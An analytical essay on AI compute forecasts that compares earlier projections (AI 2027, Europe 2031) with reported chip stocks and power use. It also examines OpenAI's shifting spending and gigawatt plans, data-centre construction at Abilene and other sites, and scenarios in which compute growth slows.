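| OpenAI's compute in 2025 | Average | 1 million | about 0.9 million |
| OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 | Flow | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned |

Dean's forecast of the chip stock has been very accurate. Its figure of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 falls between the number in operation and the number sold. Its figure of 40 million for the end of 2026 will probably be slightly low, even though chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023.

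OpenAI's compute is also close to the forecast. It averaged about 0.9 million H100-equivalents over 2025, compared with Dean's 1 million, though it quadrupled during the year and ended at 1.7 million. OpenAI's share of the compute in operation was around 10%, compared with 9% in the forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, about the same as Dean's 10 GW.

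Dean underestimated spending, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Dean gives $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another. Worldwide spending in 2026 is close to what Dean expected for 2027. Some of it pays for buildings and power equipment for later chips, but AI compute probably also costs more than Dean assumed.

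The largest error in the forecast is in power use, which is already well above the predicted level, although the number of chips is about right. Dean allowed 1,000 W for an H100 and its share of the data centre, whereas EPRI and Epoch AI used 1,500 to 1,700 W. On the later estimates, each H100-equivalent sold by the end of 2025 needed 1,200 to 1,500 W. If power per H100-equivalent falls by a factor of 1.26 a year, as Dean assumed, 100 million of them would need 75 to 95 GW at the end of 2027 rather than 60 GW.

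In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored each of its predictions by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, but compute growth "mostly on pace". Because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, a simple average gives 75%. The group preferred to average by category because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress than the other measures.

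Supply in 2025 was an easy test of the forecast because, by April 2025, chip makers had already planned most of that year's production and companies had announced their budgets. The match for 2026 is better evidence for the method.

The possible exception was the largest training run. Dean has the leading company finish a model of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ in February 2026. A third, of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would now be in training:

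*38 million H100-equivalents × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million in use*

The 14% is the company's share of the world's compute, and the 36% is the portion of that compute it uses for training. At 30% utilisation, 1.9 million H100-equivalents would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. But the largest known run, Grok 4, used only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In February, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had gone substantially beyond GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. The project stressed that it was very unsure because companies reveal so little.

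The gap is probably because Dean assigns 36–40% to training and treats that share as a single run, when it covers all the training a company does over many months. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used only about a tenth of its research and development compute.

### From 435 GW to 300 GW

Dean's text stops at 2027, but the spreadsheet behind the AI Futures Project's forecast goes further. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by Daan Juijn and colleagues about Europe's place in a world with advanced AI, has its own *Compute Forecast* (2026), which cites the spreadsheet for a world total of 435 GW by 2030. *Europe 2031* projects a slower path, from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031.

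Comparing the original 435 GW for 2030 with the later 373 GW for 2031 understates the revision, because the figures are a year apart. An apparent earlier draft of Europe 2031 gives the AI Futures Project's newer figure for 2030 as 300 GW, almost a third less than the original. Juijn and colleagues extended that figure to 2031 with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which growth slows as the total approaches a ceiling, and got 373 GW.

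The original 435 GW is hard to derive from Dean's text. In Dean's table, AI power grows by 33 GW in 2027. If yearly additions then grew 1.25× a year, in line with the warning about wafers, the total would be about 220 GW at the end of 2030, or perhaps 240 GW if newer chips draw more power for their size. To reach 435 GW, the additions would need to grow about 1.8× a year. The spreadsheet apparently assumes much faster growth than the text, possibly because AI helps expand chip production in the story. If so, the 435 GW depends on *AI 2027* more than Europe 2031 suggests when it calls the compute forecast independent of the group's other predictions.

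The revision therefore moved the projection closer to a limit Dean had described in 2025. Even so, 300 GW is three times the total Epoch AI used to check its median scenario, and only slightly below RAND's 327 GW.

The newer AI Futures Project forecast is harder to find than the projection based on it, and there is no clear sign that it has been published separately. The draft of Europe 2031 said the forecast would appear soon as part of an "AI 2030" scenario, and the June 2026 version still called it forthcoming. In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario whose website would be the natural place for the forecast. The project's blog had listed no separate compute forecast by early October, although it had published a forecast of China's progress in lithography, which Dean co-wrote. Without the compute forecast's calculations, outsiders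 can check the 300 GW figure only indirectly.

### The lithography limit

Lithography machines use light to print chip patterns onto wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of these machines will be the main reason for slower growth in AI power. That growth has already slowed from 3.4× a year to about 2.2×, and the forecast is for 1.25× by 2031. A steady decline from 2.2× to 1.25× over five years would multiply AI power by about twelve, from 30 GW to roughly 370 GW.

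Dean applied the factor of 1.25 to the number of chips made each year, while Europe 2031 applies it to the total power of all the chips in use. If the total grows from 300 GW to 373 GW in a year, chip makers have to add 73 GW, more than twice what Dean expected them to add in 2027.

Juijn and colleagues checked whether the 373 GW in Europe 2031 is physically possible. Starting from an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, they assumed that there would be around 700 EUV machines by 2031. If the machines made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW. But phones and other computers need advanced chips too, so Europe 2031 sets the limit at half of that, 390 to 430 GW, and its 373 GW is within that limit.

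The result depends on AI getting half of the machines' output. Going from 30 GW to 373 GW takes 343 GW of new chips, or 39% to 44% of everything the machines could make, and more if some of the new chips replace old ones. If AI got only a third of the output, the limit would be 260 to 290 GW and the projection would be impossible. AI chips used about 3% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2023, so they would have to take up a very large part of the industry's capacity within a few years. AI companies can probably outbid phone makers, but Europe 2031 calls the 50% limit "conservative" without showing that they will.

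The check explains why the original projection had to be lowered. Reaching 435 GW would take about 405 GW of new chips by 2030, but half of the world's EUV capacity could supply about that much only by 2031.

### Europe's share

For Europe, Juijn and colleagues added up the existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW in their database instead of extending a trend. Total capacity comes to about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, when it would be 5% to 6% of the world total. Europe 2031 assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced, whether publicly or privately.

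The database's figures may be too high because some announced projects will fail, or too low because companies haven't yet made other plans public. Juijn and colleagues expect these errors to partly cancel out. They may do so in the total, but they affect different years. Failures and delays would lower the figures for the next few years, while missing plans matter most around 2030, because few companies have announced anything that far ahead.

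This may explain why Europe's share in the forecast rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back. On a smooth path to 373 GW, the world would have about 125 GW at the start of 2028, so 8% would be 10 GW. Europe would need five times its end-2026 capacity within about a year, or eight times within two years if the 8% refers to the end of 2028. The later fall may mean only that the list of announcements runs out.

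A few projects can also change the total a lot. Between the draft and final version of Europe 2031, Europe's projected capacity for 2031 rose from about 17.5 GW to almost 21 GW, and France's share rose from 24% to 37%. France's projected capacity therefore rose from about 4 GW to almost 8 GW, which accounts for the whole increase.

Europe 2031 lists nearly 24 GW of announced sites outside the US and China, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, but gives those countries 11% of the total, or about 41 GW. The US gets the remainder, a little under 70%. The AI Futures Project had divided almost everything between the US (84%) and China (16%) by the end of the decade. The forecasts therefore differ on where companies will put the chips, rather than on how many there will be.

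In an alternative ending, Europe adopts an ambitious compute policy and reaches 15% of the world's compute by 2031. The world total stays the same because chip makers are already near full capacity, so European demand can only redirect their output. Most of Europe's gain comes from the US share, which falls by about nine percentage points.

### Compute in the timeline updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will automate AI research, and it revised its dates several times in 2026. Compute enters its model directly as "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human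 researchers, which together moved the start back about half a year, to mid-2028, and the end back a year, to mid-2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought by August that reality was moving at 70–90% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. They added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

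The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, the one among them who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7×, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their own model, the chance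 of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

To get the November dates, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated measures such as the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic, and kept only those runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate. They did not use a new compute forecast. Compute had been roughly on schedule, but their view of how much AI was already contributing to research had changed.

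Compute may still have contributed to the acceleration itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. The November forecast would then depend more on chip supply than its methods suggest, because progress could keep accelerating at the recent rate only if companies kept expanding their research compute.

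## Turning OpenAI's announced plans into a scenario

Both *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* used company announcements as inputs. OpenAI is a good case for judging how reliable such announcements are, because it has given several dollar totals since January 2025 and outsiders can follow construction at its main sites. The totals went from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion, then down to $600 billion and up to $856 billion. Much of the variation arises because the figures cover different things.

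### What each total covers

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a venture that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in US data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. This is a construction budget, and other companies pay for much of it. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank will own the hardware at all seven US sites.

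By November 2025, OpenAI had committed up to $1.4 trillion in deals with cloud and chip companies, as Smith (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. These commitments run for eight years, twice as long as the Stargate budget, and include computing at other sites. The two totals also overlap, because OpenAI's payments to Oracle for Stargate sites help Oracle recover its spending on those sites.

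In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Futurism called this a "massive downshift" to less than half of the original $1.4 trillion commitment, but it treated the $1.4 trillion as spending through 2030. HSBC had estimated that the same commitments would amount to $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030 and reach $1.4 trillion only by 2033 (Fortune, 2025). On HSBC's timetable, $600 billion is a cut of about a quarter.

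Even that may be too much. Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI forecasts spending $665 billion on running and training its AI, only 16% below HSBC's figure. Much of a long contract can fall after 2030. OpenAI had committed $250 billion to Microsoft without disclosing a schedule. The investor Tunguz assumed it would spend $10 billion in 2028, $20 billion in 2029 and $60 billion in 2030, which leaves more than half of the contract for 2031.

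Later figures are higher. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported the first increase in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure", while February's covered compute, so part of the 43% increase may come from a wider definition.

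| Reported | Total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Building US data centres for OpenAI, largely with partners' money | Four years |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Deals with cloud and chip companies | Eight years |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | OpenAI's compute spending | To 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | OpenAI's compute spending | To 2030 |
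| September 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030 |

杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reported in November that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, had added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, less than the last two figures. His total assumes every project goes ahead on schedule. If the categories match, $136 billion to $242 billion of OpenAI's plan is not covered by disclosed contracts.

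The plan also depends on a revenue forecast that OpenAI keeps raising. OpenAI expected 2030 revenue of about $200 billion when Smith wrote, more than $280 billion in February 2026 and $350 billion in July. Stan puts this year's revenue at roughly $36 billion, so reaching the July forecast would take growth of about 1.8× a year for four years. A forecaster who uses the $856 billion is therefore also assuming that OpenAI's revenue will grow almost tenfold by 2030.

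Even the largest total, $856 billion, implies that growth in OpenAI's compute spending will slow. If spending kept tripling each year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would pass that total during 2029. Reaching it at the end of 2030 instead requires steady growth of about 1.65× a year, and reaching $600 billion requires 1.45×. At 1.65×, spending in 2030 alone would be around $365 billion, more than OpenAI's forecast revenue. Spending would probably have to rise by more even amounts each year, unless the total includes money that partners will pay.

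### The same plans in gigawatts

Power capacity is easier to compare across announcements, because it doesn't depend on who pays or when. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled two years in a row, to about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, then:

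*yearly growth = (12 ÷ 1.9)^(1/2) ≈ 2.5*

Growth is 2.3× a year if the phrase means 10 GW, or 2.8× if it means 15 GW. Both rates are slower than the tripling in each of the previous two years.

In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it would have 30 GW by 2030 (Quartz, 2026). If it has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its capacity will grow by less than 1.4× a year in between. HSBC had described an aim of 36 GW by the end of the decade, so the capacity target fell by a sixth, while the spending plan later rose. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI had identified a little over 8 GW of the 30 and could see where another 14 GW might come from. That leaves up to 8 GW with no known source.

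Dividing OpenAI's spending by the cost of building a gigawatt would give the wrong capacity, because OpenAI mostly rents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the Texas campus at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of IT power. That is $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $29 billion if the power for cooling and other overheads is also counted. At those prices, 30 GW would cost $870 billion to $1.1 trillion to build. OpenAI can plan for 30 GW and still spend less than this by 2030 because the owner pays for the chips up front and OpenAI pays the owner back over the length of the contract.

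Individual sites offer a way to test the 2027 forecast. Epoch AI lists the IT power of large data centres and the companies that use them, with expected dates for future buildings. The sites that list OpenAI as a user add up as follows, with 30% added for overheads:

| End of year | IT power of listed sites | Whole facilities | OpenAI's figure or outside forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.9 GW |
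| 2026 | 3.2 GW | 4.2 GW | 5 to 6 GW |
| 2027 | 4.7 to 5.7 GW | 6 to 7.4 GW | "low double-digit" GW |
| 2028 | 12.7 GW | 16.5 GW | none |

The range for 2027 depends on whether to count buildings with an expected date of 1 January 2028. The list captured about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity in 2025, even counting in full the sites OpenAI shares with Microsoft. If it still misses about a quarter, OpenAI has about 5.4 GW now, in line with the outside forecasts, and will have 8 to 10 GW at the end of 2027. So only the bottom of the internal forecast's range looks achievable, unless OpenAI rents more capacity that already exists or can be finished quickly.

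### Why a lab can grow faster than the world

OpenAI's planned growth of 2.5× a year is faster than the worldwide growth in AI power, which seems to be roughly 1.9× a year. OpenAI can grow faster than the total because other companies use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the total, but their frontier AI labs may have used only half of that. The five labs together probably had less than half of the world's compute.

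The rest served Google's cloud customers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements, smaller AI developers, and models for images, biology and robotics. A leading lab can outbid these users or rent from a rival. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals up to 30% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal did not increase the world's total computing power.

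Based on the figures for all chips sold, OpenAI's 1.9 GW was 6% to 8% of the world's AI power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI has 12 GW two years later and the world total grows 1.9× a year, its share would be 11% to 14%. The world total leaves room for that growth, and even 30 GW in 2030 would be 15% of the roughly 200 GW that current trends suggest. But it would be 30% of the 100 GW that Epoch AI used to check its scenarios, and Anthropic is also expanding quickly.

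The growth of one lab's compute is therefore a poor guide to the growth of the world's compute. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple their compute would require worldwide investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It does not think this is feasible unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests the labs are already competing for scarce supply.

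### A ladder of firmness

OpenAI's plans range from hopes to working computers. A forecaster can sort them by how much would have to go wrong for the capacity not to appear:

| Rung | What outsiders can check | Example from OpenAI | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Investor memos, letters of intent | 30 GW by 2030 | The company changes its mind |
| Signed contract | Leases, cloud contracts | 10 GW lease in Ohio | The contract has conditions, or the supplier can't raise the money |
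| Financed project | Loans, guarantees, share sales | First half of the Ohio campus | Permits, power or equipment arrive late |
| Site under construction | Permits, satellite images | Shackelford County, Texas | The work slows, or another company takes the building |
| Operating capacity | Statements by the owner or supplier | 618 MW at Abilene, Texas | The company rents it to someone else |

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shows how weak a letter of intent, the lowest level of commitment, can be. Nvidia signed one for $100 billion but took a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

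A contract is firmer, but it doesn't always require OpenAI to pay the full amount. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals" and seeks flexible contracts. She adds in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that technical and commercial milestones help decide when projects advance. For example, OpenAI's contract with the cloud company CoreWeave has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum, according to Bernstein.

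The supplier also has to raise the money. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 GW, most of it still in development. They also report that Oracle's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $23.7 billion, and that Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares.

One project can be on several rungs at once. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Nvidia will back the financing of only the first 5 GW (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, gives 4.25 GW for this phase and 8 GW for the campus. The lower figures may leave out cooling and other overheads. By either set of figures,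 about half of the campus has a signed lease but no backing from Nvidia.

### How Abilene moved up the ladder

Workers began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings at Abilene, the most advanced Stargate site, in May 2024, eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate. The $500 billion therefore included at least one project already under construction, and a forecaster who added the announcement to a list of existing sites would have counted Abilene twice.

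An air permit application contained blueprints of the first two buildings, and filings with a Texas regulator gave dates for finishing their interiors. Satellite images later showed how far construction had progressed. Epoch AI measures chillers and cooling towers in such images because a building's cooling needs depend on how much power its equipment uses. It also looks at parked cars and construction vehicles to judge whether crews are still working.

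A 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, but the other six needed a 1 GW substation that was still unfinished in January 2026. Crusoe, the company building the campus, also installed gas turbines with 360 MW of initial capacity. The installation took 13 months, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-centre construction.

The first building started operating in September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began, and the second followed in December. Each has 103 MW of IT power. The next two show the limits of satellite evidence. They looked complete in March 2026, and in April Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operating. Days later, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which moved the start dates of the third and fourth buildings to late May and those of the last two from July to November.

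Even late May may have been too early. The third and fourth buildings were still not online in June, although building permits had given a date of March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which cites a press release by Crusoe. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, bringing the total to 824 MW. Oracle had given no date for them, so Epoch AI based its estimate on how long an earlier building took.

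These delays are short for a project of this size, a few months in a construction period of about two and a half years. OpenAI's compute at Abilene is reduced more by the loss of a planned expansion from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. OpenAI decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. This hardly changes a forecast of the world's compute, because Epoch AI still expects 672 MW of IT power there by November 2027.

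Stargate's next Texas site, in Shackelford County, shows why a forecaster should track power separately from buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists 1,400 MW of IT power planned and none online as of July 2026. Construction had begun a year earlier, but the permit for the site's gas engines covered only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. In November, Texas replaced that permit with one for 2,582 MW, Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter. The state's governor-elect has promised to pause all data-centre permits, so similar sites that don't yet have a permit may have to wait.

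How often projects fail is much less clear. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* repeats a claim that about half of the US data centres due to open are facing delay or cancellation. Cancellations matter much more than delays in a scenario that ends in 2030, because a building that opens six months late still counts in full by then.

### Can cash flow support the commitments?

Other companies have made commitments on a similar scale. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. In a November securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune.

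A forecaster can't add these totals together, because they overlap. When Anthropic commits to renting computing from Amazon, and Amazon commits to buying the chips and leasing the buildings, both commitments cover the same data centre. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come to about $690 billion, and some of that money will pay for assets already counted in the $3 trillion.

The five large companies have so far paid for most of their investment from income, but that is ending. In June, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary in its *AI data centers*. Capital spending had been growing about 70% a year. Suppose that spending and cash flow both start at $100, and that spending grows 70% a year while cash flow grows 25%. The companies would have to find $45 from savings,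 loans or new shares in the first year and $133 in the second. They could do this for a while, since they are among the most profitable companies in the world, but not until 2030 at that pace.

OpenAI depends much more on outside money. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which would cover about 40% of the gap. HSBC, using different assumptions, had estimated a shortfall of $207 billion. The expected cash burn fell slightly between May and July even though planned spending had risen since February, partly because partners finance much of the construction. Their financing moves the risk to companies such as Oracle without removing it.

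Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. That conclusion is plausible for 2027, since companies have already raised or promised much of the money. The study is much weaker evidence for 2029 and 2030, when the plans depend on revenue that AI companies have yet to earn.

### Which rung for which scenario

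The table below shows OpenAI's projected capacity at the end of 2030 for each rung. The first row assumes that builders finish every site on Epoch AI's list and start no others, and it includes overheads.

| What the scenario counts | OpenAI's capacity | Growth per year from 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sites, operating or due by the end of 2028 | about 16 GW | 1.5× |
| The same, plus the first phase in Ohio | about 21 GW | 1.6× |
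| The same, plus the whole Ohio lease | about 26 GW | 1.7× |
| OpenAI's ambition | 30 GW | 1.7× |

A conservative scenario should count operating capacity and buildings that are visibly under construction with permitted power, and assume the unfinished buildings open six months to a year late. Its total should be below 16 GW, because several of the listed sites had only foundations in April 2026, and the one at Lordstown, Ohio, had no large data-centre construction. The delay matters most in the early years. If everything due in 2027 arrived a year late, OpenAI would end 2027 with about 5 GW instead of 8 to 10.

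An aggressive scenario is best based on OpenAI's signed contracts, assuming every project is delivered in full and on time. OpenAI could still exceed that capacity by signing more contracts before 2030. Its stated ambition has changed too often to be an input and works better as a check. A scenario that gives OpenAI much more than 30 GW assumes more growth than the company has told investors to expect.

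The plausibility of Epoch AI's median scenario depends on how much of OpenAI's planned capacity is counted. The scenario's $200 billion cluster would draw roughly 9 to 13 GW in 2030. That is 30% to 43% of OpenAI's capacity if the company achieves its ambition, but 55% to 80% if it has only the sites on Epoch AI's list. No company is known to devote so much of its compute to a single training run, so for the median scenario to happen, OpenAI or a rival of similar size would have to build much more than is now under construction.

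## Scenarios in which compute growth slows

Any conservative scenario includes a slowdown, and its cause determines when growth slows and by how much. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investors lose interest after disappointing progress. Growth could also slow even if investors stay interested, because larger projects take longer to build and budgets can't keep multiplying. OpenAI's own plans imply that its computing capacity will grow much more slowly after 2027. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain abilities if compute growth slowed.

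### Larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the argument about construction times in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). Nobody knows how much money AI would make with a thousand times as much compute. Investors therefore prefer to pay for a smaller expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round lasts at least as long as its lead time, which Edelman and Ho count from the planning of a project to the release of the model it produces. Lead times rise with scale:

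| What the expansion requires | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
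| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud customers can reserve up to about a thousand chips with a few days' notice or less. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Chip makers wait 12 to 18 months for new equipment and then need time to install it. A new factory takes around three years to build, and permits can add several more years.

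Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in investment lengthens lead times by about a year. A straight line fitted to the table gives the same figure if renting is treated as a $30 million investment. But that figure depends heavily on the entry for a new chip factory, a scale of investment that no AI company has reached. Without that entry, each tenfold increase adds eight or nine months.

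Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Its spending on compute had grown 2.2× in a year, from around $6 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, its compute would grow 67-fold to $1 trillion in 5.3 years, or around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach $1 trillion around 2035.

The difference in lead time alone can't explain a five-year delay. A 67-fold increase lengthens lead times by only 1.8 years, which would move the date to about 2032. The rest comes from accumulation, because each expansion has to wait for the results of the one before it. Growing 2.2-fold adds 0.34 years to the lead time, so the first step takes 1.34 years instead of one, the second 1.68 and the fifth 2.7. Over five steps the extra time comes to:

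*0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 5 years*

This reproduces the published delay. By the fifth step, investment is growing only about 1.3× a year.

Later in the same article, Edelman and Ho write that lead times might increase by only four months "instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase. This suggests that eight months was their main estimate, but they don't reconcile it with the figure of one year. The delay would be a little over three years at eight months per tenfold increase, and less than two years at four months.

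The claim that delays accumulate is harder to defend than the table, because companies often start the next project before they have seen what the last one earns. OpenAI signed its lease for the 10 GW campus in Ohio while two of the eight buildings at Abilene were still unfinished. If all the steps overlapped like this, only the 1.8 years would remain. Edelman and Ho mention other ways to save time, such as applying for permits before the money is available, or using better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn. They are still confident about the direction of the effect, but not about its size.

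So far the rule has done badly for individual companies. It implies that OpenAI's compute spending should have grown about 1.8× in the first year, but the company planned to triple it in 2026, and Anthropic's spending has been growing even faster. Edelman and Ho also missed on Meta's Hyperion, which they expected in late 2029 or 2030 and used as an example of a project with a four-to-five-year lead time. Epoch AI now expects more than 1.6 GW of IT power there by January 2028.

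It is an early test, since most of the delay comes after the first few steps. A company can also avoid the wait by renting compute that someone else has already built, as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus. The industry as a whole can't do this, so the rule may describe the world's compute better than OpenAI's. Edelman and Ho also limited their claim to a company's total compute. They expected the largest training runs to keep growing 5× a year for another year or two, because companies could use a larger share of their chips for training.

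### When budgets stop growing

A funding slowdown starts from the same growth in spending and asks how long anyone can afford it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The Abilene campus was designed for 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips, or about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is an increase of roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. If the pace holds until 2028, the six years from 2022 will have brought a 2,000-fold gain:

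*3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000*

Only part of this growth comes from better chips. A dollar buys about 1.4× as much computing speed each year, so spending has to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows at 1.4× a year, and the next 2,000-fold gain takes much longer:

*years needed = log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 22.6*

A gain that took six years would then last until about 2050.

The date of 2028 comes from the cost of a single training system. The largest systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and about $25 billion in 2026, growth of around 2.35× a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. A very rich company could just about afford the 2028 system. The 2030 system would cost more than twice the revenue that OpenAI hopes to have that year, so nobody could pay for it unless AI had become extraordinarily profitable by then. The scenario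 applies only if AI has not become that profitable.

The length of the slowdown depends on what happens to chips and budgets after 2028:

| Assumption after 2028 | Growth in compute per year | Years for another 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets, price-performance grows 1.4× | 1.4× | 23 |
| Flat budgets, price-performance grows 1.49×, Epoch AI's current figure | 1.49× | 19 |
| Budgets grow 10%, price-performance grows 1.4× | 1.54× | 18 |
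| Flat budgets, price-performance grows 1.2× | 1.2× | 42 |

Assuming completely flat budgets for two decades seems too pessimistic, since AI companies would probably keep gaining customers even if their models improved slowly. Growth can also be calculated from chip supply. If factories make 1.3× as much chip area each year and each unit of area becomes 1.2× as fast, compute grows by 1.56× a year, which is about the same as the third row.

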